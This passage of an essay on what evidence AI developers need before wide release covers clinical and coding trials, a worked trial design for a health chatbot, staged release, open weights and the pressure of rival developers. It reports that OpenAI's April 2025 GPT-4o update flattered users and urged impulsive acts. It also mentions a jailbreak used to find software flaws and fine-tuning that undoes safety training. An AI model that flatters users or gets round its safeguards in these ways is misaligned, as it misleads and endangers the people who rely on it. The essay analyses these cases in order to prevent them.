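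The best estimate for Penda is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. The model costs about four cents per patient, so if the estimate is right, Penda pays $8 in model fees for each failure it prevents. Someone who acts on expected values would keep the tool, while someone who wants proof of benefit would drop it or run a larger trial. The proposed standard requires only good reason to expect a net benefit, and this evidence arguably meets it for these clinics. It would not support releasing the same model directly to patients, who have no clinical officer to overrule it.

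### Screening for breast cancer

A larger trial in Sweden produced a clearer result. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram there. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, compared this with a system in which AI sorted the scans by risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read most of the scans, and two read the riskiest. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports that the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of the two methods.

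| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The last row shows the main outcome. Cancers that appear between screenings are often ones that the radiologists missed or that are growing fast, so their rate is closer to what matters to patients than the number of cancers found. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from about 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided in advance that AI-supported screening would pass if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it narrowly passed. It also found more cancers with no more false alarms and less work for radiologists, so the case for using it is strong.

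Even so, the size of the benefit is uncertain. The percentages imply that radiologists found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it, a difference of 76. But only about 11 fewer cancers appeared between screenings. Some of the other 65 may have been slow-growing cancers that the next screening would have caught in time, or that would never have made the woman ill. Treating a cancer that would never have made a woman ill harms her. To find out how many lives the AI saves, researchers would have to follow the women for many more years.

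This trial was easier to design than a trial of a chatbot, because reading mammograms is a single task with a known right answer. But the main results came out in January 2026, almost five years after the first women joined in April 2021. A chatbot's developer would have replaced its model several times by then. OpenAI, for example, had retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT before the randomized trial in Nairobi was published.

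### What users believe about their own gains

Asking users whether a system helps them is faster than running a trial, but their answers can be more favorable than the measured results. In the first Nairobi study, every officer with the tool who answered a survey said that it improved the care they gave, and 75% said the effect was "substantial", though the patients' results were much less clear.

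METR, the nonprofit that reviewed Anthropic's Risk Reports, measured this kind of mistake in early 2025. It asked 16 experienced programmers to do 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Beforehand, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterward, they thought it had cut their time by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI.

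The slowdown is out of date. METR began a second study later in 2025 and reported in February 2026 that programmers from the first study now seemed to be about 18% faster with AI, and newly recruited ones about 4% faster, although both confidence intervals included zero. METR considered these figures unreliable, and probably too low, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held back some tasks to avoid doing them without AI, and these were likely to be the ones where AI helped most.

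The finding about self-reports is less dated because it concerns people rather than models. The programmers were experts who had just finished the work, yet they got the direction of the effect wrong. Someone who asks a chatbot about a headache and feels reassured is even less likely to know whether the advice was good.

METR struggled to find people willing to work without AI, which is another reason to test early. Before a release, nobody has the new system, so it's easy to form a comparison group. A year after the release, the people willing to go without it may be too few or too unusual for a fair comparison.

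### A trial for a health chatbot

Suppose a company has built a chatbot that reads people's medical records and advises them on new symptoms. It has passed benchmarks and expert review, and the company wants to know whether it does more good than harm. The figures below are invented to illustrate what the company would have to decide.

The company recruits adults who have a new symptom and are deciding what to do about it. It randomly gives half of them the chatbot. The others are the comparison group and do whatever they would have done anyway, which may mean calling a doctor, searching the web or asking an older chatbot.

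After 30 days, doctors read the medical records without knowing which group each person was in. They count needless emergency visits and dangerous delays, in which someone who needed urgent care got it late. They count every such delay, not just those that bad advice caused, because a good chatbot also prevents delays that would have happened without it. They also review each death, but deaths would be too rare to compare between groups.

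**Weights.** Before the trial starts, a panel of patients and doctors decides how many needless visits are as bad as one dangerous delay. Suppose most say 40, and nearly all answers fall between 20 and 100.

**Sample size.** The company expects the following results for every 1,000 people:

| | Usual choices | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous delays | 10 | 7 |
| Needless emergency visits | 40 | 60 |

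At a weight of 40, preventing three delays is worth 120 points and causing 20 needless visits costs 20, so the net benefit is 100 points per 1,000 people, or d = 0.1 per person. A standard formula gives the number of people needed in each group:

n = 7.84 × (v₁ + v₂)/d²

Here v₁ and v₂ are the variances of people's scores in the two groups, and their sum is about 27. The factor 7.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real benefit of this size at the usual 5% significance level. The result is about 21,200 people per group. If up to 15% of participants drop out, the company should recruit 50,000 in total.

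Because d is squared, a benefit half as large would take about four times as many people to detect. This explains much of the uncertainty in Nairobi. Agweyu and colleagues planned their trial to detect a fall in treatment failures from 2% to 1%. Detecting a fall from 2% to 1.5% would take more than 30,000 patients by the same formula, adjusted because patients of the same officer tend to have similar results.

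**Pass mark.** The company announces in advance that the chatbot will pass only if the whole 95% confidence interval for its net benefit is above zero at every weight from 20 to 100. If the results turn out as expected, they will look like this:

| Needless visits as bad as one delay | Net benefit per 1,000 people | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | +10 | −8 to +28 |
| 20 | +40 | +5 to +75 |
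| 40 | +100 | +30 to +170 |
| 100 | +280 | +105 to +455 |

The chatbot passes, although someone who thought a delay was only ten times as bad as a needless visit would not be convinced. A company that could choose this weight after seeing the results could make many failures look like successes. The pass mark is stricter than requiring a positive best estimate, which would be enough for someone who acts on expected values. This strictness is reasonable when the company running the trial also profits from a pass.

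**Subgroups.** A chatbot can harm one group even when the average result is good, so the company names a few groups in advance, such as people over 75, people without a regular doctor and people who write poor English. If one of these groups makes up a tenth of the participants, its confidence interval at a weight of 40 will be about 220 points wide on each side, and the company could not tell a benefit of 100 points from a loss of 100. It can recruit more people from that group, or accept a weaker test that only rules out a large loss. It should not search through dozens of groups afterward, because about one in 20 will show a significant difference by chance.

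An independent board should also check the results early and stop the trial if the chatbot group clearly has more delays. In Nairobi, such a board reviewed safety after the first 1,000 patients.

A trial of this size is well within a large developer's means. It would cost $10 million at $200 per participant, and would need about one in every 6,000 of the people who ask ChatGPT about their health in a given week. With a 30-day follow-up, it could be finished in a few months, provided the company didn't change the model during the trial. The result might not hold for a later model, and the studies by Bean and colleagues suggest that a better benchmark score alone would not show that it did. A smaller trial comparing the new model with the old one could at least rule out the new one being much worse.

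### A system with thousands of uses

For a single foreseeable use, a developer can get good evidence about common benefits and harms before wide release. A general-purpose chatbot has too many uses to run a separate trial of each. But some uses are more common or more dangerous than others, so a developer can choose which to study by sampling what people do with an earlier version, or with the new one in a limited test.

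Suppose a company draws 10,000 conversations at random, removes names and sorts them by purpose. Of these, 500 are about health, and 20 of those describe a possible emergency. Twenty is too few to judge the quality of the advice, so the company can use a filter to find 1,000 more, have doctors review them, and weight the results by the 0.2% share that emergencies make up of all conversations. It can do the same for conversations about debt, legal deadlines or suicide. The most common and most dangerous uses would get a randomized trial, others would get expert review, and harmless ones, such as suggesting names for a cat, would get neither.

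The company can then estimate the overall net benefit per conversation by multiplying each use's net benefit by its share of conversations and adding the results. It can also see how much its conclusion depends on uses it has not tested. If trials find a net benefit across uses that make up 60% of conversations, the other 40% would reverse the result only if their average net harm were more than one and a half times the average net benefit of the tested uses.

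A sample of conversations can miss rare uses. A use that makes up one in 10,000 conversations has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of 10,000, yet it would occur 100,000 times a week in a service with a billion weekly conversations. Conversations with an earlier version reveal little about how people will use an ability that only the new version has. Reading conversations also can't show what people would have done without the chatbot, which requires a comparison group.

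A developer could test all uses at once by randomizing access to the whole product and tracking people's health, income, free time and losses to fraud. Each use would then count in proportion to how often people chose it, including uses that nobody had thought to test. But the effects of uncommon uses would be hard to detect. If only one participant in 20 asked about an urgent symptom, the trial would need at least 20 times as many people to detect the same effect on dangerous delays as a trial in which every participant asked about one, or more than 400,000 in each group. A whole-product trial could detect large effects on how people spend their time or money, but a developer would still need separate trials for the uses where a wrong answer can kill.

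## Releasing in stages and watching for rare harms

The 50,000-person trial of a health chatbot would give it to about 25,000 people. If the chatbot seriously harmed one user in 100,000, there would be a 78% chance that the trial included no cases. A developer can look for rarer harms with a staged release, giving a system to a small group first and widening access as evidence comes in. Premise 3 allows this because it requires enough evidence before wide release, not before anyone outside the company uses the system.

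### How many users it takes to see a rare harm

Suppose a harm strikes a share r of users, each independently of the others. One user escapes it with probability 1 − r, so all n early users escape it with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. When r is small, this is very close to:

chance of seeing no case = e^(−rn)

For a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, the chance of seeing none has to fall to 5%. That happens when rn is about 3, so the developer needs about 3/r users. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

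| Share of users harmed | Users needed for a 95% chance of seeing a case | People harmed among a billion users |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 100 |

The rule also works in reverse. If none of n users is harmed, the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate of harm is below 3/n. If none of the 25,000 people in the trial suffered a particular harm, it could still affect as many as one in 8,300 users, or 120,000 in a billion.

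Kalra and Paddock (2016), in the RAND Corporation's *Driving to Safety*, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. About 1.09 people died per 100 million miles driven in the United States. To show with 95% confidence that they were no deadlier than human drivers, driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles (3 divided by that rate) without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. Waymo's cars had driven almost 275 million miles by June 2026, but only after release.

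A good car would probably fail this test anyway. If its death rate were 20% below that of human drivers, it would average 2.4 deaths in 275 million miles, with only a 9% chance of none. Kalra and Paddock calculated that demonstrating an improvement of that size would take billions of miles.

Chatbot developers can reach large numbers of users more easily. Seeing a one-in-100,000 harm takes 300,000 users, and 1,000 times that many people ask ChatGPT about their health each week. But the rule assumes that the developer notices every case. If only one harmed user in ten reports the harm, the developer needs three million users. The rule also assumes that early users resemble later ones. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice only to people who take a particular drug, and none of the early users take it, adding more users like them will not reveal the problem.

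### From one case to a cause

A case is only a reason to investigate, because most bad things that happen to a chatbot's users would have happened anyway. Suppose one person in 100,000 dies of a stroke at home each month, and a chatbot doubles that risk. Among 300,000 users, the developer should expect six deaths a month instead of three. But even if the chatbot had no effect, six or more users would die this way in about 8% of months. By the formula used for the health trial, the developer would need about 2.4 million people with the chatbot and as many without it to detect the difference reliably.

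A harm is easier to trace to a system if it almost never occurs otherwise, because even a handful of cases would stand out. Chatbots also leave better evidence than drugs, because the developer may have a record of the conversation. The record might show that a chatbot told someone with stroke symptoms to lie down. It can't show whether the person would otherwise have called an ambulance, but the developer should fix the advice either way. A developer can therefore have good reason to pause a release long before anyone could prove that the system had killed someone.

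### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an updated GPT-4o that was often sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people and also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The fault came from post-training, in which OpenAI rewards answers that score well on several measures, such as whether they are correct, safe and popular with users. For this update, it added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also made changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main score's influence, which had been limiting sycophancy.

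Before launch, the model generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small number of users who got it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. But nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and none of the tests required for launch measured it, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while.

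OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good metrics because of a few people's negative impressions. OpenAI released the update because users had reacted well, and later called this decision "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the instructions that the model receives with every conversation, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account that OpenAI published first.

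OpenAI then said that problems with a model's behavior, including deception, unreliability and personality, could now block a launch even if the only evidence was testers' judgment. It began adding tests for sycophancy, planned an extra trial phase for volunteers in some cases, and promised to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. It had not announced this update in advance because it expected users to notice little difference.

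The A/B test was a limited release, and it failed because it measured users' approval. People tend to like flattery, so their approval was poor evidence that the model was good for them. A test with ten times as many users would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong answer. However, expanding the release more slowly might have limited the damage. If OpenAI had paused at 1% of users for a few days and read a sample of their conversations, it could have found the fault while five million people or fewer were affected.

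### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic restricted the release of its model Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 for another reason. The model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and Anthropic wanted to give defenders a head start over attackers. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) notes that the model was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before the company announced it.

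On April 7, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) made a model available to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old one that let attackers remotely crash any machine running the OpenBSD operating system. If Anthropic had released the model to everyone at once, criminals could have searched for such flaws at the same time as the people trying to fix them.

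A handful of people in a private online forum got into the model on the first day of the restricted release and kept using it, though not for cybersecurity, according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through an outside vendor's systems. Tech Brew (2026) wrote that the incident raised questions about how well a limited rollout works. A release to about 50 organizations can include thousands of employees and contractors, any of whom could let someone else in.

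By May 22, partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's update on *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser. Progress was slower in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75. Most of the reports were recent, but some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up.

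The pace did not pick up much. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) counted 202 fixes for 26,153 findings by early September. In *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, Poireault (2026) reported only 217 fixes by November. Yet The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reported in October that the project had verified at least 129,000 flaws. The 217 cannot include every fix, since Mozilla alone had made more than that by May. Garrity used Anthropic's public ledger of disclosures, which may omit companies that fix their own code. Most likely, the head start helped large companies with security teams much more than it helped volunteers.

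The head start was also short. On June 2, Anthropic added about 150 organizations in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), predicted that many other companies would have similar models within six to 12 months, and wrote that it had yet to develop safeguards strong enough for general release. One week later, it publicly released Fable 5, a new model of the same class with filters that pass risky requests to a weaker model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Testers had spent thousands of hours attacking those filters, so the decision may have been sound. But Anthropic had not specified in its earlier announcements what test the safeguards would have to pass, so outsiders could not easily judge what had changed in a week.

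Three days after the launch, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, and used it to identify software flaws. Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same flaws, so the jailbreak seems to have added little risk. The company added a filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also stops more harmless requests. In late June, the government let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Fable 5 returned for everyone on July 1.

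In August Anthropic began widening access in a different way, through security products that run Claude Mythos 5 in the background and give the customer only a patch or an alert (Anthropic, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). The customer gets help with defense but cannot ask the model to write an attack.

These stages gave some defenders time, but they could reveal little about how the public would use such a model, because the early users were security professionals. A developer that wants to estimate net benefit has to choose its early users for that purpose.

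### Designing the stages

After a successful trial, a staged release of the health chatbot might look like this. The figures are invented, except those in the third column, which follow from the rule of three.

| Stage | Users | Rarest harm it would probably reveal | Shortest duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 2 weeks |
| Applicants chosen by lottery | 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 month |
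| Everyone in one region who wants it | 3 million | 1 in a million | 3 months |

People who volunteer for a new chatbot are likely to be younger, healthier and better with computers than its eventual users. The company should therefore make sure that the subgroups it named for its trial, such as people without a regular doctor, are well represented, even if that takes longer. Admitting people by lottery helps the company tell which outcomes the chatbot caused. If a million people apply and the company admits 300,000 at random, the other 700,000 form a comparison group while they wait.

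OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o suggests that companies should watch more than ratings and hours of use, which show only whether people like a system. The developer of a health chatbot also needs to know whether users who described an emergency went to a hospital, and what doctors think of a random sample of conversations. Some of this monitoring reduces privacy. Anthropic requires customers who use Fable 5 to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that this requirement hurts the company with customers.

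The company should decide before each stage what would make it pause. Suppose it expects three deaths a month from strokes at home among the 300,000 users even if the chatbot is harmless. If it pauses at six deaths in a month, it has an 8% chance of pausing a harmless chatbot in a given month and a 55% chance of pausing one that doubles the risk. If it waits for eight, those chances fall to 1% and 26%. People can reasonably prefer either rule, but a company that chooses after seeing seven deaths will be tempted to choose eight to avoid pausing.

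Some warnings are not numerical. OpenAI had no rule for what to do when its testers disagreed with its numbers, and in June 2026 Anthropic and the government had no shared scale for judging a jailbreak. Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks by how much more they let an attacker do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how much skill they require, and how easily others could find them. A developer could set a response for each score, such as adding a new filter within a day.

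Incident reports reveal harms the developer did not think to measure. Users need an easy way to submit them, and so do doctors and relatives, because a person whom the chatbot talked out of going to the hospital may have died or may not know the advice was wrong. The developer can also contact a random sample of users a week after a serious conversation. If the sample turns up ten cases for every one that people had reported, the developer can estimate how many cases go unreported.

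Finally, the company needs to be able to return to the previous version. OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o within about a day because it still had a working version. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 within hours of the government's order, but customers who had built products on it had to switch to other models without warning. If a company keeps the old version running during each stage, it can withdraw the new one without leaving users with nothing, which also makes the decision to withdraw it easier.

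Stages can differ in how cautious the system is, as well as in who gets access. Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Axios that Fable 5's filters were "deliberately more conservative" at launch, and the company expects them to block fewer harmless requests as testing continues. A health chatbot could similarly start by sending anyone with chest pain to a doctor and take on harder cases later.

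### Early users as test subjects

One objection to staged release is that it uses the first users as test subjects. Suppose a chatbot seriously harms one user in 1,000. A first stage of 3,000 people would harm about three of them so that the company could fix the fault for everyone else. Medical studies with that kind of risk normally require informed consent and review by an ethics board.

Releasing to everyone at once is also an experiment, with more subjects and less supervision. A fault that harms one user in a thousand would harm 300,000 people in a release to 300 million. Early users face no greater risk in a staged release than they would in an immediate wide one, and they are more likely to get help if something goes wrong.

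This is a good defense of staging over immediate wide release, but it does not excuse a company from asking permission. People invited to a volunteer phase can read about the risks and decline, while those placed in an A/B test may not know that their chatbot has changed. Asking for consent also weakens the evidence, since volunteers differ from other users, and people who know they have a new version may be more careful with it. A reasonable compromise is to test small changes of wording on anyone, but to ask first when a change could affect someone's health, money or state of mind. After GPT-4o, it should be clear that this includes changes to a chatbot's personality.

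Users' consent does not cover harms to outsiders, such as a person whose bank is hacked by someone using the new model. To limit those harms, the developer has to keep the first group of users small and trustworthy, even though it will learn less from them about how the public will behave.

### Weights that nobody can recall

Releasing a system in stages depends on being able to stop the release. When the government objected to Fable 5, Anthropic could shut it off because the model ran on computers that Anthropic or its partners controlled. If Anthropic had published the weights on June 9, no order could have removed the copies people had downloaded by June 12.

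The original safeguards may not last either. Filters that run alongside an open-weight model are easy to switch off. Tse and colleagues also cite research in which training on a small number of harmful examples undid a model's safety training. One skilled team can remove the safeguards and publish the altered model for everyone else. Further training on ordinary data also sometimes weakens safeguards by accident.

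But there are strong reasons to value open weights. A hospital can run an open model on its own machines, so patients' records never leave the building. Speakers of a language that large companies neglect can adapt the model to their needs. Researchers can study the numbers inside it, which some safety research requires, and check the developer's claims for themselves. Nobody can take the model away, either. Fable 5's customers lost access overnight because of a dispute they had no part in, whereas a clinic with its own copy of an open model would have kept its access.

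The framework that Concordia AI and Z.AI published in November 2026 is meant to keep most of these benefits by moving the checks ahead of publication. It sorts models into three zones. In the green zone, the risk is broadly acceptable even if someone removes the safeguards, and the developer can publish the weights. In the yellow zone, the developer should restrict access or widen it in stages, for example by hosting the model or giving it to approved researchers while deciding whether to publish the weights. In the red zone, the developer should suspend the release.

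To choose a zone, the developer has to test the most dangerous version that others could make, as well as the one it plans to publish. Its own staff should try to retrain the model for attacks and see how capable it becomes. Tse and colleagues also recommend treating an ability as dangerous at a lower level than in a closed model, since the developer can't narrow access later. The most durable safeguard they describe is removing hazardous material from the training data, because a model can't recall what it never learned. This is only a partial defense, since users can still supply such material themselves.

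Z.AI released its model GLM-5.3 in stages in August 2026. Approved security partners tested the model first, then more people could use a hosted version, and the company published the weights only after it had finished its safety evaluations. During a hosted stage, developers can use the rule of three to look for harms in ordinary use. They cannot see what people will do once the model can be altered, so the worst-case tests are necessary too.

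The framework sets no numerical boundaries between zones, so developers have to make the hardest judgment themselves, weighing a model's abilities, its likely users and settings, and society's defenses together. Two companies could therefore put the same model in different zones, and the less cautious one would determine whether it became public, because only one of them has to publish it.

### Slow harms

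Adding users does not help detect harms that take a long time to appear. If 300,000 people each use a chatbot for a month, their combined use is 25,000 years, but none of them has used it for more than a month, so an effect that appears after two years will be absent from the data. In its first account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

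Loss of skill is one such harm, and it is easy to overlook because people perform well as long as they have the tool. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared examinations done without AI before and after four Polish centers introduced it to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients in the three months before and 22.4% in the three months after. The patients or the doctors' workload may also have changed, so the AI was not necessarily the cause. A developer could start testing people without the tool during a staged release and repeat the test every few months.

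Dependence is harder to measure, because heavy use can mean either that a product is useful or that a person cannot stop. The company could ask some volunteers to go without the chatbot for a week and see how they sleep, whom they talk to and whether they can still make ordinary decisions. It would have to do this early, because once people rely on AI they may be unwilling to give it up, as many of METR's programmers were.

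Other slow harms depend on how many people in one place use a system. A clinic stays open if 1% of its patients use a chatbot instead of visiting, but it may close if half of them do, and then people who never used the chatbot lose their doctor. This is the reason for offering the health chatbot to a whole region before the whole country. Clinics can take years to close, though, and doctors who trained with AI will take even longer to reach senior posts. No company will wait that long, but a developer can include its best guess about these effects in its pre-release estimate, with a wide margin for error, and keep measuring them in the first region.

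## Whether the duty should fall on developers

Premise 4 is that the developer is the right party to gather the evidence. A developer could have duties to check whether a release will do more good than harm, to publish the result, and to withhold the system if the result is bad. An objection to one duty may not apply to the others. For example, if rivals would release a similar system anyway, that may be a reason to go ahead after a bad result, but it is not a reason to skip the check.

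### The cost of waiting

Anyone who decides whether a product may go on sale can make the mistake of allowing one that does harm or holding back one that would help. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide without better evidence of its safety. The drug turned out to cause severe birth defects and harmed about 10,000 babies, mostly in countries that had allowed it. In 1962 Congress responded by requiring companies to prove that new drugs work.

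In the early 1970s the pharmacologist William Wardell found that many useful drugs had reached patients in Britain years before patients in the United States, a delay that became known as the drug lag. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the 1962 law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half and had cost patients more than it saved them. Others replied that the number of new drugs was also falling in other countries, and that many of the missing drugs might have been useless.

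Critics of the FDA also explained why a regulator would be too strict. The victims of a harmful drug can be identified, and their families complain to Congress, while someone who dies for lack of an unapproved drug usually never learns that the drug existed. But a company that judges its own product has the opposite incentive, because it loses sales while it waits and may never pay for the harm. Delays in drug approval are therefore a better argument against requiring government approval than against asking developers to check.

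The best-known estimate of the harm that waiting for safer AI could cause comes from *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 study of driverless cars by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation. They modeled 500 possible futures, two of which appear in RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017).

| | Slightly better than people | Nearly perfect |
|---|---|---|
| Year of release | 2020 | 2040 |
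| Safety at release, compared with human drivers | 10% better | About 90% better |
| Years until the cars drive 80% of all miles | 40 | 30 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In this comparison, waiting to release autonomous vehicles leads to 520,000 more deaths. Early release saved more lives over the long term in every future that Kalra and Groves modeled, and over the short term in most of them. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* reports that early release also did better than waiting until the cars were 75% safer.

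Very little of this gain comes from the first cars. About 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. If driverless cars covered 5% of all miles and were 10% safer, they would save about 185 lives a year. The rest comes later, as the cars become safer and more common. Kalra and Groves expect wide use to speed up both changes. Early release is worth much less if a developer can make the same improvements in simulation or with a small fleet.

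Kalra also worried that a crash could cause a backlash that halted the whole industry, so she thought the cars should be released when they were somewhere between slightly better than the average human driver and nearly perfect. She added that there was no accepted way to tell how safe the cars were before people used them widely. By her earlier calculation with Paddock, demonstrating even a 20% reduction in deaths would take billions of miles of driving.

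The study is a reason not to set a very high pass mark, but it is compatible with checking. A car 10% safer than human drivers would meet the proposed standard. The early-release scenario also depends on the assumption that the cars are safer, which somebody has to check.

Whether a trial is worth the delay depends partly on how long it takes. Suppose a health chatbot has an 80% chance of saving 100 lives a month and a 20% chance of causing 150 deaths a month, and that without a trial nobody would notice the harm for six months. Releasing it untested leads to 0.2 × 150 × 6, or 180, expected deaths. In each month that a trial delays the release, the chatbot would have been expected to save 0.8 × 100, or 80, lives. A trial that was sure to reveal the harm would therefore be worth running if it took less than two and a quarter months. Now suppose the company plans to publish the weights, and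 the harm would continue for two years because nobody could recall them. A trial of up to nine months would then be worthwhile.

So a three-month trial of the hosted chatbot would do more harm than releasing it untested. But if the company paid for more staff and finished in two months, the trial would lead to only 160 deaths, which is better than either a three-month trial or none. The FDA's critics won a similar reform in 1992, when Congress let the agency charge companies fees and hire more reviewers. Review times roughly halved over the next decade.

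Early release makes most sense when the benefit is large and urgent, and when the developer would notice any harm quickly and could withdraw the product. Most new chatbots don't fit that description well, because during a delay people can keep using the version being replaced and miss only the improvements.

### Concrete benefits and conjectured harms

A check takes longer if it has to cover every imaginable harm. Harsimony (2026), in *Prioritize real benefits over speculative harms*, proposes a default rule to prevent this. If something has clear benefits and critics can only speculate about its harms, society should go ahead, then reconsider if the harms appear. For example, people enjoy driverless cars, and the cars crash less often than human drivers, while the risk that terrorists will hack them is speculative. The opposite rule would have stopped the Wright brothers, whose experiments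 were certainly dangerous and might not have led to anything useful.

However, the benefits of a new system are also speculative before its release. Harsimony accepts that speculative benefits and speculative harms must be weighed against each other, so the rule is a stronger reason to keep a chatbot that is already helping people than to launch an untested one. The Wrights risked their own lives for years before they carried a passenger.

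The rule also works badly when a harm is irreversible or hard to see. Harsimony concedes that the absence of the most dramatic AI disasters so far is weak evidence that they won't happen, because nobody would be writing blog posts if they had. Some people think these risks are too large for any rule of thumb, and Harsimony accepts that they may be right.

The opposing view is that whoever imposes a risk must justify it. The Wingspread Statement of 1998, by a group of scientists, lawyers and campaigners, put the burden of proof on the proponent of an activity rather than the public. The moral argument is that a developer chooses the risk and profits from it, while many of the people exposed to it do neither. But people who block a useful product also expose others to risk. If developers had to answer every conjecture about harm, critics could stop any release by inventing new ones faster than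 the developer could test them.

There is also a practical reason to put the burden on the developer, since a company that has to show a benefit has a reason to investigate its system's effects. If critics have to prove harm instead, a company that never counts dangerous delays will win by default, because the critics can't count them without its records.

It would be fair for critics to first give some evidence that a harm is plausible, such as a failed test or a similar incident, and for the developer then to investigate. The unease of OpenAI's own testers about the GPT-4o update should have been enough to prompt an investigation, though a bare suggestion that the update might weaken family life would not have been. Weaker evidence should be enough when the harm would be irreversible.

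### If rivals would release anyway

A developer that finds that its system would do more harm than good may still think that withholding it would achieve nothing. *‘They’re playing with our lives’: AI researcher quits Anthropic* (The Straits Times, 2026) notes that Anthropic has removed its pledge to halt development if it could not control its models' risks. Anthropic reasoned that if a careful company stops alone, careless ones will set the pace. This reasoning treats safety as a collective-action problem, in which choices that are sensible for each company lead to a bad result for everyone.

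Withholding a harmful product can increase total harm if users move to a worse rival. Suppose a company's product would do 100 units of net harm a year and a rival's would do 150 with the same users. If the company withholds its product and 80% of its users move to the rival, the harm rises to 120. If only half of them move, it falls to 75. Withholding the product makes things worse only if more than two-thirds of the users move. A company can investigate how many would move, but it can't make the comparison unless it has measured the harm its own product does.

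This reasoning causes problems when every company follows it. Suppose companies A and B have equally harmful products, and if only one company held its product back, 80% of its users would switch to the other's. The table shows the total harm.

| | B releases | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| A releases | 200 | 180 |
| A holds back | 180 | 0 |

If B is going to release, A can prevent only 20 units of harm by holding back, and vice versa. Each can truthfully say that its own restraint would hardly matter, although together they could prevent all 200 units. Each expects the other to release, and is right only because the other reasons the same way. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026, knows many people in this position. *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) describes them as feeling that if they stop, less conscientious people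 will take their place, and if they continue, they may take part in enormous harm.

A developer can promise to hold back if its competitors do too, and it loses nothing if they refuse. The collective-action argument is therefore a good reason to drop an unconditional promise, but it is an equally good reason to make a conditional one and to ask for a law that binds every developer. Anthropic's policy, for example, commits it to match its competitors' safeguards in some circumstances, and the company also lobbies for regulation.

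Conditional promises work only if each company can see what the others are doing. Benton points out that outsiders cannot see the most advanced work. Benton adds that companies that agreed to joint restraints would currently risk liability under antitrust law, which limits agreements between competitors. The government would have to remove that legal risk.

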